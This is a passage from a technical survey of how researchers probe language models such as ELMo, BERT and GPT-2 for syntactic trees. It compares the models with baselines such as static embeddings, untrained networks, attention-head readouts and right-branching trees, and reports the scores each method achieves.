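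On the Penn Treebank, always guessing the most common relation would label about 11% of edges correctly, and a random tree would get about 9% of edges right. These rates are close, so the contrast does not come from labels being easier to guess blindly.

Tenney and colleagues found a similarly high baseline for labels when they supplied both the word and its correct head. On an English web treebank, static GloVe vectors gave an F1 score of 75.0, ELMo's input layer 80.4 and BERT-base's subword embeddings 80.1. The full ELMo and BERT-base models reached 93.9 and 95.1.

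In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with fastText's static embeddings and with one-hot vectors, which encode only a word's identity, using probes of varying complexity. With very simple probes, one-hot vectors almost always beat BERT at labelling parts of speech and dependency edges. The researchers consider this result nonsensical as a measure of linguistic knowledge, and explain it by how heavily both tasks depend on word identity. But BERT and similar models did far better than the static vectors at full dependency parsing. A high labelling score is therefore weak evidence that a model represents sentence structure, and predicting which word each word attaches to is the more informative test.

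### What "layer 0" contains

Researchers often call the input layer "layer 0" and treat it as a baseline for word identity. ELMo0 and the input layers of models with rotary encoding fit that description, but BERT's input layer normally includes position as well.

Arps and colleagues describe their baseline as the output of multilingual BERT's embedding layer and call the embeddings context-insensitive, meaning that no other word in the sentence affects a vector. They do not mention removing position, so the vectors most likely include it. If so, the English UAS of 45.6% reflects both word identity and position, and identity alone would probably score lower. The 45.6% figure cannot be compared directly with ELMo0's 26.8%, because the treebank, annotation and metric all differ.

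Position matters a great deal here because it can break the ties that defeat a static probe. In *The dog chased the cat*, suppose that B maps the position part of each vector at right angles to the word part and adds 1.5 to the distance for every position between two words:

| Pair | Identity alone | Identity and position | Gold edge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* – *chased* | 1 | 2.5 | yes |
| first *the* – *dog* | 2 | 3.5 | yes |
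| second *the* – *cat* | 2 | 3.5 | yes |
| *chased* – *cat* | 1 | 4 | yes |
| first *the* – second *the* | 0 | 4.5 | no |
| *chased* – second *the* | 3 | 4.5 | no |
| *dog* – second *the* | 2 | 5 | no |
| first *the* – *chased* | 3 | 6 | no |
| *dog* – *cat* | 2 | 6.5 | no |
| first *the* – *cat* | 2 | 8 | no |

The four gold edges are now the four shortest links, so the probe recovers the whole tree. Word identity alone gave two or three edges, and the chain alone gives three. An input layer that includes position can thus support some genuine parsing before any attention layer has combined information from different words.

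Word position may also have made the labels in the study by Arps and colleagues easier to predict, since an English noun near the start of a sentence is more likely to be a subject. The effect is probably modest, because Tenney and colleagues' baseline for BERT used the learned subword embeddings without position, and labels were still largely predictable from them when the correct head was given.

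Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, treat the input layers of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa as uncontextualised baselines but note that the vectors also encode where a word "sits in a sentence". They also built a baseline by concatenating a 300-dimensional fastText vector with one of BERT's 768-dimensional position vectors. The two parts occupy separate coordinates, so a probe can map them exactly at right angles, as in the table above, whereas it can do so only approximately with BERT's own input layer.

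Another way to remove position from BERT, without altering its embedding layer, is to pass the words of each sentence through the model one at a time, as Pal and Pawar (2024) did in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*. Every word then has the same position, so position cancels when the probe takes the difference between two vectors. Each word's embedding is static even at the deepest layer. Tree recovery from BERT's vectors worsened from layer to layer, while GPT-2's scores with a linear probe remained moderately high. The decline in BERT suggests that its deeper layers do not simply make information about individual words more useful for parsing.

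### Static vectors with distance added

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used a more flexible probe in *What Does BERT Look At?* to measure how much of a parse tree word identity and word order recover together. Their baseline is a small neural network with one hidden layer. For each word, it scores every other word in the sentence as a possible head, using the GloVe vectors of the two words and the linear distance between them, with separate features for words to the left and to the right.

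This network, which used word identity and distance, reached a UAS of 58% on the development section of the Penn Treebank, compared with 26% for always choosing the next word as the head. A probe that used only BERT's attention weights, which measure how much each word draws on every other, scored 61%. Combining those weights with GloVe vectors raised the score to 77%.

The network that scores 58% receives distances as well as word identities, so its score does not measure what word identity alone recovers. The score is also not comparable with ELMo0's 26.8%, because the network can learn rules that a linear distance probe on static vectors cannot express, such as attaching *the* to a noun shortly after it.

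Such a rule is still limited, because the network receives only the two words and the distance between them. In *the morning flight*, the determiner belongs to *flight*, but *morning* is also a noun and is closer. Clark and colleagues found that the word immediately after a determiner was its head in only 51.7% of cases. In the other cases, a probe often needs information about the words in between to choose correctly, and neither static vectors nor distance provides it.

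## What an untrained network adds

A contextual network mixes information about the surrounding words into each word's vector, even when its weights are random. The untrained-network baseline measures how much this mixing helps a probe recover parse trees. The usual probe is trained on the output of a network with the same architecture as the model under study but random weights. The probe's score reflects the architecture and its own training, and the trained model's lead over that score reflects pretraining.

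### Origins of the baseline

The idea of fixing a random network and training only a classifier on top of it comes from reservoir computing, an older technique. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) used it to study sentence vectors in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*. They passed pretrained word vectors through encoders that condense a sentence into a single vector, then trained classifiers to predict ten properties of the sentence from that vector.

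In one task, a classifier sorted sentences into eight classes by the depth of their parse trees. A plain average of the word vectors gave an accuracy of 37.1%. An untrained bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, reached 46.2%, and the same network trained to translate English into German reached 52.3%. Training it to predict the next sentence instead gave 44.6%, less than the untrained network. The untrained LSTM was also 70.6% accurate at detecting whether two neighbouring words had changed places, while the plain average was at chance. Conneau and colleagues point out that multiplying word vectors by a random recurrent matrix acts as a form of positional encoding.

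*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) applied the baseline to vectors for single words. One task was supertagging, in which a classifier gives each word one of about 1,300 labels describing how the word combines with its neighbours. A correct sequence of supertags leaves few possible parses. The table compares three sources of supertags: the most frequent tag for each word, an untrained LSTM, and a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

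| Classifier training data | Most frequent tag (%) | Untrained LSTM (%) | Language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 50,000 sentences) | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

When the classifier is trained on all the data, the untrained network achieves 64% of the language model's gain over the most-frequent-tag baseline, but with 1% of the data it achieves none. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a word's neighbours from its vector, and these were more accurate with the untrained LSTM than with any trained one. Training had therefore made the neighbours' identities harder to recover, so the trained networks' higher tagging scores must come from something else.

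An untrained baseline's score thus depends on the amount of training data and the flexibility of the probe. Zhang and Bowman's classifier had a hidden layer of 1,000 units. A structural probe is linear and can memorise much less, but researchers usually train it on a full treebank, which favours the untrained network.

### Why averaging neighbours yields the chain

Decay0, the distance-weighted average of ELMo0 vectors, is the simplest way to add context without learning. A word d positions away has weight 1/2^d relative to the word itself.

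Suppose that a long sentence contains no repeated words, and that the word vectors e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Up to a constant factor, Decay0 gives word i the vector

uᵢ = sum over all words j of 2^(−|i − j|) · eⱼ

Away from the ends of the sentence, the squared length of this vector is 1 + 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 5/3. The squared distance between two words also depends on their dot product, which measures how much their averages overlap. If the words are d positions apart, each of the d + 1 words from one to the other contributes 2^(−d), because its distances to the two ends add up to d. The words outside this stretch contribute another 2^(−d) · 2/3 in total. The dot product is therefore 2^(−d) · (d + 5/3), and the squared distance is

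‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² = 10/3 − 2 · 2^(−d) · (d + 5/3)

This equals 0.67, 1.50, 2.17 and 2.63 for d = 1 to 4, and it approaches 3.33 as d grows. Because it increases with linear distance, the minimum spanning tree is the chain that links each word to the next, without any contribution needed from the probe's map B.

Averaging also fixes the main fault of static vectors, which place two copies of the same word at distance 0. Under Decay0 the copies differ because their neighbours differ. Suppose *the dog chased the* occurs in the middle of a long sentence. After a small correction to the formula for the repeated word, neighbours within this stretch are 0.54 apart and the two copies of *the* are 0.64 apart, so the recovered tree still links each word to the next.

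Hewitt and Manning's results fit this account, with a UUAS of 48.9% for the chain and 51.7% for Decay0. Real ELMo0 vectors are not at right angles, so the probe has to learn a map that makes them roughly perpendicular. The extra 2.8 points probably come from word identity, but Decay0 mixes each word's vector with those of the other words in the sentence. The word itself gets only a third of the total weight, its two neighbours together get another third, and the rest of the sentence shares the last third. The weights are the same on both sides, so the vector does not record whether a neighbour came before or after the word.

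### What random recurrence adds

Proj0 passes the same ELMo0 vectors through a bidirectional LSTM layer with random weights and reaches a UUAS of 59.8%. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a memory vector:

new memory = f · old memory + i · g

Here g is a nonlinear function of the current word and the previous output. The gates f and i hold numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks, all weights were random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 and the biases were zero. Such small weights keep both gates near 1/2, so the direct trace of a word in the memory roughly halves at every step, the same rate of decay as in Decay0.

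The random LSTM preserves two distinctions that Decay0 loses, one between left and right neighbours and one between a word and its neighbours. It reads the sentence once in each direction and concatenates the two outputs, so the probe can treat left and right neighbours differently. It also uses one random matrix for the current word and another for the previous output. A word therefore affects its own vector differently from its neighbour's, and the vector for *dog* after *the* does not resemble a blend of the two words. Word identity also survives, because random matrices of this size seldom map different words to similar vectors.

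*Announced his resignation* shows how a linear probe can use this. The chain links *announced* to *his*, but the gold edges join *his* to *resignation* and *resignation* to *announced*. Suppose that B keeps one unit of squared distance for each position between two words, and adds an axis that responds to possessives and, more weakly, to a possessive just before the word. *His* might then be at 2 on this axis, *resignation* at 1 and *announced* at 0:

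| Pair | Positions apart | Added by the new axis | Squared distance | Gold edge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *his* – *resignation* | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| *announced* – *resignation* | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| *announced* – *his* | 1 | 4 | 5 | no |

The spanning tree now contains both gold edges. Decay0 cannot recover both from context alone, because *announced* and *resignation* carry equally strong traces of *his*. It would have to rely on *announced* being a verb and *resignation* a noun.

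The resulting tree differs from the chain by one link, which skips a function word. This fits Hewitt and Manning's observation that Proj0's trees mostly depart from the chain in simple ways. Proj0 scores 10.9 points higher than the chain, or about two edges in a 20-edge sentence. An average sentence has nearly two determiners, so links that skip them and similar words could account for a good part of the gain.

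Proj0's ability to separate left from right may also explain why it identifies the root in 64.4% of sentences, compared with 54.3% for both ELMo0 and Decay0. In *The dog that slept chased the cat*, the word *that* just before *slept* is a sign that *slept* is not the main verb. Proj0's vector for *slept* contains this information in a form that a depth probe can use. Decay0 leaves the same trace of *that* in *dog*, the word before it, as in *slept*, the word after it.

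#### Fading with distance

If a word's trace halves at each step, only 1/32 of it remains after five steps. Random recurrence should therefore help little with long edges, such as the one between *Smith* and *announced* in Collins's sentence. In a related experiment, Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's trained input layer and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, which preserve the lengths of vectors. The random network's F1 score for labelling relations fell rapidly as the distance between a word and its head grew, while the trained ELMo's score fell by only 7 points from adjacent words to words separated by eight others.

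Across their tasks, Tenney and colleagues attribute more than 70% of ELMo's improvement over static vectors to the learned weights and the rest to the architecture. For UUAS, the architecture accounts for about 66%, since Proj0 covers 33 of the 50 points between ELMo0 and ELMo's first layer. The tasks probably explain most of this difference. Tenney and colleagues told the classifier which words to consider, but a tree probe needs word order to find them. ELMo0 contains no word order, so any mixing that favours nearby words raises UUAS a lot.

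### What random attention does

A transformer mixes words differently from an LSTM. Each attention layer gives a word a weighted average of vectors computed from all the words it can attend to, and a residual connection adds the word's own vector back in. The attention weights depend on the words and their positions in a trained transformer, but are often nearly equal in an untrained one.

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, worked out when this happens. Before training, the scores that determine the attention weights are random, and their spread depends on the scale of the query and key matrices. Attention is almost uniform below a critical scale, while above it each word attends to only a few others, chosen at random. Their theory is exact only for very long sequences, but for a sentence of 20 words it would put the threshold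 at a score standard deviation of about 2.4. At BERT-base's usual starting scale, where parameters have a standard deviation of 0.02, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so its attention starts close to uniform.

Uniform attention contributes nothing to a structural probe's distances. If x̄ is the average of the input vectors, V the matrix that attention applies to it and α the strength of the residual connection, then the output for word i is

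hᵢ = α xᵢ + V x̄

The second term is the same for every word in the sentence, so it cancels when the probe subtracts one vector from another:

hᵢ − hⱼ = α (xᵢ − xⱼ)

Each word's vector now includes information from the other words, but the differences between vectors are the same as at the input, up to a constant. What an LSTM adds to each vector does not cancel when one is subtracted from another, because an LSTM gives nearby words more weight than distant ones.

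Without a residual connection (α = 0), every word would have the same vector, which Giorlandino and Goldt call rank collapse, and no probe could recover a tree. They measured how similar the word vectors in untrained BERT models become from layer to layer, and found that a strong enough residual connection keeps the vectors distinct.

The other parts of a transformer layer act on each word separately. A feed-forward network applies a random nonlinear function to the word's vector, and normalisation rescales it. Neither can add information about other words. But the nonlinear function can entangle the word and position parts of the vector, which makes both harder for a linear probe to use. Its input is the sum of the word's vector and the sentence average, so the same word in the same position has a slightly different vector in each sentence, for reasons unrelated to syntax.

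In an untrained BERT, position vectors are the only source of word order. Without them, swapping two input words would swap their outputs and change nothing else.

#### Random attention in GPT-type models

In GPT and similar models, attention is causal, meaning that each word can attend only to itself and to earlier words. This restriction introduces word order even without position vectors. Under uniform causal attention, the first word's output is its own vector, the second word's is the average of two vectors, and the i-th word's is the average of the first i. Neighbouring averages have most of their words in common. If the word vectors are again of length 1 and at right angles, the squared distance between the averages for positions i and j, with i the earlier one, is

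1/i − 1/j

For any given word, the embedding distance to another word increases with how far apart the two are in the sentence, so the minimum spanning tree is again the chain linking each word to the next. A residual connection adds about the same amount to the distance between every pair, so it does not change the tree.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, tested random six-layer models on short strings of digits and symbols. They counted how often the nearer of two earlier positions had the more similar vector. The share was about half at the input layer, as expected by chance, and at least 97% after one random attention layer.

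However, the signal weakens quickly at later positions. The squared distance is 0.5 between the first two words but only 0.009 between the tenth and the eleventh. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports a matching effect in a random attention block, where the variance of the vectors at position i shrinks as 1/i and the first position stands out. In real sentences, differences between the words could easily hide the small distances at later positions.

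These results do not include tree probes, but they suggest that the untrained baseline will vary across models. GPT-J's input layer, like ELMo's, contains no position information, so random causal layers could raise UUAS above the input layer's, as Proj0 does for ELMo. A random BERT has no comparable advantage over its input, which already includes position information.

### Untrained multilingual BERT

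Arps and colleagues tested two random versions of multilingual BERT with DepProbe, on the same treebanks and at the same middle layers as the trained model. One version keeps the trained embeddings and has random weights in every layer above them (random contextualisation). The other has random weights throughout.

| Language | Trained embeddings, random layers: relation accuracy (%) | UAS (%) | Change in UAS from the input layer | All weights random: relation accuracy (%) | UAS (%) |
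|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 65.4 | 31.0 | −12.3 | 60.6 | 38.9 |
| English | 66.4 | 41.9 | −3.7 | 58.4 | 37.8 |
| French | 70.9 | 40.6 | −7.6 | 63.7 | 39.8 |
| German | 75.2 | 46.4 | −3.3 | 64.6 | 39.6 |
| Russian | 71.0 | 42.0 | −4.6 | 58.4 | 36.1 |

Even when all the network's weights are random, the English probe attaches 37.8% of words to the correct head. A random tree over 15 words would contain on average only 13% of the gold edges, even ignoring direction. The untrained network still gives each word piece and each position its own vector, and the probe can learn from the treebank how to use these vectors to predict heads.

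Trained embeddings give a higher UAS than the fully random network in four of the five languages, by between 0.8 points in French and 6.8 in German. In Arabic, the fully random network leads by 7.9 points. Arps and colleagues write the opposite in the text accompanying their tables, that the fully random network attaches words better in every language except Arabic. They also write that trained embeddings improve relation accuracy by 4.8 to 12.6 points, which matches the tables exactly, so the tables seem to be labeled correctly and the sentence about attachment is probably a mistake.

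Relation labels depend heavily on the word itself. With trained embeddings, relation accuracy in the random layers stays within about one point of the input layer in every language. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's vectors into many features that are each active only occasionally. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, features became less tied to particular words in the later layers of trained models, while most features in random models responded to one or a few words at every depth.

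Replacing the embeddings with random vectors lowers relation accuracy. Trained vectors place a rare noun near other nouns, so the probe can label it even if it seldom or never appears in the treebank. A random vector identifies the word but carries no information about what kind of word it is. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, random embeddings worked as well as trained ones for tagging when the classifier had all the data, but worse when it had less. DepProbe's label classifier is linear, so it cannot memorise a separate label for each of tens of thousands of unrelated vectors, however much data it has. This may be why relation accuracy falls by more than 10 points even in German, which has a very large treebank.

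#### Why random layers help ELMo but not BERT

A random LSTM layer more than doubles ELMo0's UUAS, whereas random transformer layers reduce UAS in all five languages. The results use different metrics and treebanks, so only the direction of the change is comparable. The directions most likely differ because ELMo0 contains no word order until the LSTM adds it, while multilingual BERT's input layer almost certainly includes position vectors already, so random layers can at best preserve that information.

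The type of mixing adds to the contrast, since a random LSTM gives more weight to nearby words and near-uniform attention does not. Depth probably matters as well, because Proj0 has one random layer, while the probed vectors in multilingual BERT have passed through six or seven, each applying another random nonlinear function. This distortion should reduce attachment accuracy more than labelling accuracy, because the probe has to compare small differences in position between pairs of words to predict attachment, but only has to identify a word roughly to predict its label.

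Deep random networks with other architectures can also do worse than their own input. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, an untrained convolutional encoder with position vectors and eight layers classified tree depth correctly in 30.3% of sentences, compared with 37.1% for a plain average of its input word vectors. Testing a random LSTM over BERT's input layer, or a random transformer with only one layer, would help to separate the effects of input, mixing and depth.

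### Choices that change the baseline

An untrained network's score can depend on which layer is tested. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks, the first layer reached 85.4% on supertagging and the second 83.5%. The second layer was worse for identifying a word's immediate neighbours but better for identifying more distant ones. Arps and colleagues chose their layers to suit the trained model, and an untrained network may well do better at an earlier layer. Choosing the best layer separately for each network would give a stricter baseline.

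Researchers also have to decide which parts of the network to randomise. Trained embeddings contain information about word classes. Keeping them in the baseline isolates what the later layers learned, while randomising them includes that information in the trained model's lead. Arps and colleagues call the part they keep both the "embedding layer" and the "embedding matrix", so it is unclear whether the position vectors stay trained. If they don't, some of the drop in UAS from the input layer could be due to the new position vectors rather than the random layers.

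Embeddings can also adapt to random layers during training. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) studies models whose intermediate layers stay frozen at random values while the rest of the network learns. Heap and colleagues describe the abilities these models acquire as surprising. Such a model is not an untrained baseline, even though its intermediate layers are random, because its embeddings have been trained.

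The scale of the random weights affects how much context the vectors carry. If attention scores vary too widely, each word's vector mixes in those of a few arbitrary other words, which adds noise instead of information about word order. Zuo and colleagues found that the similarity between neighbouring positions was stable at ordinary settings but disappeared when the initial weights had both a large mean and a large spread. Training also changes the scale of the weights, so a newly initialised model differs from a trained model whose weights have been randomised. Heap and colleagues tested both kinds, randomising the trained model so that each weight matrix kept its mean and variance. On their measures, these networks resembled the trained model more closely than the newly initialised ones did.

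A single random network may be unrepresentative. Zhang and Bowman tested two, and their supertagging accuracies differed by at most 0.2 points with all of the classifier's training data and by about one point with 1% of it. Both were LSTMs, and deeper transformers could vary more. Arps and colleagues found little variation when they repeated their main experiments with different starting weights for the probe, but that does not show how much the baseline would change with another random network. Testing several random networks would be especially useful for Arabic, where trained embeddings appear to make attachment worse.

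## Trees read out without a trained probe

Some researchers avoid the ambiguity of a trained probe's score by not training anything on gold trees. They fix a rule in advance, such as "a word's head is the word it attends to most", and apply it to quantities the language model already computes. Any tree structure then comes from the model or from the rule. The rule needs checking because it can favour certain trees regardless of the model.

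### Reading heads off attention weights

A transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called attention heads. They are unrelated to the head of a word in a parse tree. BERT-base has 144 attention heads and BERT-large has 384. For each word, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the words of the sentence. The simplest way to read out an edge is to connect the word to the other word with the largest weight.

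Clark and colleagues tested every attention head in BERT-base on the Penn Treebank. The best one found the correct syntactic head for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Some attention heads did far better on a single relation. One linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, while the best fixed offset, a rule that always picks the word the same number of positions away, reached 40.0%. Another found the noun for 94.3% of determiners, so it must usually skip the words in between. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best attention head and the best offset were almost equally accurate, at 70.4% and 70.2%.

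In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) added a comparison with random weights. They used BERT-large and the English PUD treebank from Universal Dependencies, and ignored edge direction.

| Relation | Best attention head, trained BERT (%) | Most common offset (%) | Best attention head, random BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
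| Preposition | 88.8 | 38.7 | 13.7 |
| Object | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Adjective | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Coordinated word | 48.9 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| Adverbial clause | 26.6 | 10.2 | 13.3 |

Trained BERT scores far higher than random BERT on most relations, but its lead over the fixed offset depends on how much the distance between the related words varies. Most English adjectives come just before their noun, so an attention head can improve little on the fixed offset. Objects and subjects occur at many distances from their verbs, and for these relations the lead is 20 points or more.

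These scores are somewhat inflated because Htut and colleagues used the gold trees to pick the best of 384 attention heads for each relation. The same selection improved random BERT's scores only a little, so selection alone cannot explain the results. However, a parser could not select heads this way on a new sentence, where the relations are not given in advance. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) combines the best head for each relation into a single UAS for GPT-style models. Such a score measures how specialised the heads are, rather than how well the model could parse a new sentence.

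Htut and colleagues built whole trees by computing, for each attention head separately, the directed tree with the largest total attention weight. The best trees from BERT and RoBERTa were only slightly better than a directed chain, even though the researchers gave the gold root only to the models. They report that Raganato and Tiedemann found similar results in translation models in 2018.

Specialised attention heads have since turned up in many models, according to the survey in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025), but it is less clear that the models depend on them. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four attention heads in GPT-2 that pick out a verb's subject more often than a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance from the verb. In sentences such as *The woman by the window is*,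 they forced all four heads to attend only to *window*, then compared GPT-2's probabilities for a continuation that suits the woman (*amused*) and one that suits the window (*dusty*). On a scale from 0 (*window* is the subject) to 1 (*woman* is), the average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

The same intervention on four random attention heads had a larger effect in 12% of resampled comparisons, too many to conclude that the subject heads have an unusually large effect. On a second measure, which covers the whole vocabulary, the random heads had a larger effect in 3.5% of comparisons. Timkey and Linzen suggest that GPT-2 may also carry information about the subject elsewhere. If so, a head's accuracy shows that the model tracks a relation, but not that the model's predictions depend on that head.

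### Perturbed Masking

Attention weights show where a layer takes information from, but not how much that information changes the result. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measured the change itself. Their method relies on the task BERT was trained for, which is to predict words hidden behind a mask. For *Dogs often chase cats*, it works as follows:

1. Mask *cats*, run BERT and record the vector at that position, which BERT would use to guess the missing word.
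2. Mask *chase* as well, run BERT again and record the vector at the position of *cats*.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance between the two vectors. This is the impact of *chase* on *cats*.
4. Do the same for every ordered pair of words. The results form a table called the impact matrix.
5. Find the tree whose edges have the largest total impact.

*Cats* has to be masked in both runs because otherwise its vector would mostly reflect the word itself, and masking *chase* would change the vector little. A sentence of 20 words takes 210 runs, 20 with one word masked and 190 with two.

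Suppose that hiding *chase* moves the vectors for *dogs*, *often* and *cats* by 4, 3 and 5, and that hiding any other word moves them by at most 2. With *chase* as the root, the best tree attaches all three words to it, which matches the gold tree. The chain instead attaches *dogs* to *often*, which lowers the total score by at least 2.

The impact matrix does not identify the root, so Wu and colleagues supplied the gold root to every method, including the baselines. For the last step, they tried both Eisner's algorithm, which considers only trees whose edges do not cross when drawn above the sentence, and the Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which allows crossings. They also tried replacing the distance in step 3 with the drop in the probability of the correct word. They tested on PUD and WSJ10, both in Universal Dependencies. WSJ10 contains 7,422 Penn Treebank sentences of at most ten words.

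| Method | UAS on WSJ10 (%) | UAS on PUD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, vector distance, Eisner | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| BERT, probability, Eisner | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| BERT, vector distance, Chu–Liu/Edmonds | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| Directed chain, next word as head | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Directed chain, previous word as head | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |

The best version beats random BERT by 41.7 points on WSJ10 and 31.5 on PUD, but it beats the better chain by only 9.1 and 6.7 points. The other two versions do worse than that chain on PUD. Switching from Eisner's algorithm to Chu–Liu/Edmonds lowers the best version's score on PUD by 8.5 points, which is more than its lead over the chain. Part of the lead therefore depends on Eisner's algorithm ruling out crossing edges, which are rare in English. Wu and colleagues conclude that the dependencies BERT has learned are mostly simple and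 local.

BERT's lead over the chain on PUD grows from 6.7 points to 12.2 when direction is ignored, with a UUAS of 52.1% compared with 39.9%. Some of the extra edges differ from the gold tree only by convention. In *It closed on Sunday*, the method makes *on* the head of *Sunday*, which would be correct in Stanford Dependencies but not in Universal Dependencies. Unlike a trained probe, a fixed rule cannot adapt to the treebank's conventions.

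### The right-branching baseline

For phrase-structure trees, the usual word-order baseline is right-branching: each word combines with everything to its right. Here it is next to the gold tree and the opposite, left-branching tree:

```
Right-branching:  (the (dog (chased (the cat))))
Gold:             ((the dog) (chased (the cat)))
Left-branching:   ((((the dog) chased) the) cat)
```

Researchers compare these trees with the gold tree by the groups of words each brackets together, leaving out single words and the whole sentence, which every tree gets right. For *the dog chased the cat*, the gold tree has three groups: *the dog*, *chased the cat* and *the cat*. The right-branching tree has the last two but replaces *the dog* with *dog chased the cat*. Its precision and recall are both two thirds, so its F1 is 67%. The left-branching tree gets only *the dog* right, for an F1 of 33%.

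English favours right-branching trees because verbs come before their objects and prepositions before their nouns. On the Penn Treebank's test section, the right-branching baseline recovers about 71% of verb phrases and 68% of subordinate clauses, but only 24% of noun phrases. Its overall F1 is between 39 and 40, compared with 18 for random trees, and varies with small differences in evaluation.

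The baseline became a standard in grammar induction, which tries to learn a grammar from text without gold trees. Klein and Manning (2002), in *A Generative Constituent-Context Model for Improved Grammar Induction*, already described it as frequently used for supervised parsing. On the WSJ10 sentences, it had an F1 of 60, compared with 30 for random binary trees and 71 for their induced model. It even beat a simple dependency grammar that was trained on gold trees and scored 53.5.

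Klein and Manning also warned against treating the right-branching baseline as a minimum standard. They wrote that it encodes an important fact about English, so an induction system can have some success without beating it. The system has to learn from text alone that English branches to the right, whereas a researcher builds this into the baseline.

### Phrase trees from pretrained models

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, built phrase trees by measuring the difference between each pair of neighbouring words. They compared either the words' vectors or their attention weights, assuming that words in the same phrase attend to similar words. The method cuts the sentence at the largest difference, then repeats this within each part. If the four differences in *the dog chased the cat* are 1, 4, 3 and 1, the first cut falls between *dog* and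 *chased* and the second between *chased* and *the*, which yields the gold tree.

They also tested the method with a deliberate right-branching bias. It adds 1.5 times the sentence's average gap value to the first gap and steadily less to each later gap, reaching zero at the last. This makes early gaps larger, so the method tends to cut off one word at a time from the left. If the model contributed nothing and all gaps were equal, the bias alone would produce the right-branching tree and score the same 39.4 as the right-branching baseline, so a biased method should be compared with that baseline.

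Wu and colleagues also used the impact matrix to extract phrase trees. Their parser splits a sentence so that impacts are strong within each part and weak between the parts, and it too has a built-in bias toward right-branching trees.

Li and Lu (2023) later dropped this preference in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* and borrowed tests that linguists use to identify phrases. They replaced a group of words with a single mask, masked everything around it, or moved it to the start or end of the sentence. If the group is a phrase, these changes should disturb the model's vectors relatively little. They then searched all binary trees for the one with the smallest total disturbance, adjusted for the length of each group.

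The table gives F1 and the share of each kind of phrase recovered on the Penn Treebank's test section.

| Source of the trees | Right-branching bias | F1 | Noun phrases (%) | Verb phrases (%) | Subordinate clauses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees | no | 18.1 | 23 | 12 | 8 |
| Gap method, XLNet-base with random weights | no | 20.1 | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Right-branching baseline | n/a | 39.4 | 24 | 71 | 68 |
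| Gap method, BERT-base | no | 32.4 | 42 | 28 | 28 |
| Gap method, BERT-base | yes | 42.3 | 46 | 49 | 45 |
| Gap method, XLNet-base | no | 40.1 | 56 | 26 | 35 |
| Gap method, XLNet-base | yes | 48.3 | 53 | 50 | 62 |
| Perturbed Masking, BERT-base | yes | 42.1 | 45 | 47 | 52 |
| Phrase tests, BERT-base | no | 49.0 | 65 | 39 | 49 |

Without the bias, the eight pretrained models that Kim and colleagues tested scored between 32.4 and 40.1, and only XLNet-base beat the right-branching baseline. With the bias, all eight beat it, scoring between 41.3 and 48.3. BERT-base gained ten points, mainly from verb phrases and subordinate clauses, which right-branching trees already get right. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models do not properly capture the right-branching nature of English, at least as measured by their method.

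The biased scores still contain some information from the models. XLNet-base scores 8.9 points above the baseline and recovers more than twice as many noun phrases. Perturbed Masking has a smaller lead of 2.3 points over the baseline, which Wu and colleagues put at 39.8, and removing the bias lowers its score by 0.9 points.

Li and Lu's results are stronger evidence that the models represent phrases. Across four BERT and RoBERTa models, their method scored between 46.7 and 49.0, at least 6.9 points above the right-branching baseline, without a bias toward right-branching trees. It found only 39% to 43% of verb phrases, so it beat the baseline by recovering other phrases, especially noun phrases and prepositional phrases.

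All of these methods use some gold trees. Kim and colleagues used annotated sentences to choose the layer, the attention head and the measure of difference, and Li and Lu used them to choose the layer. In *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2020) object that a parser tuned this way is not truly unsupervised. They instead ranked attention heads by how clearly their weights divide a sentence into nested groups, which requires only raw text. With this method, three of the six BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa models beat the right-branching baseline, and the best scored 42.7. Two GPT-2 models scored below 30, probably because a word in GPT-2 cannot attend to later words, which makes attention patterns harder to compare.

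### Bias hidden in the parser

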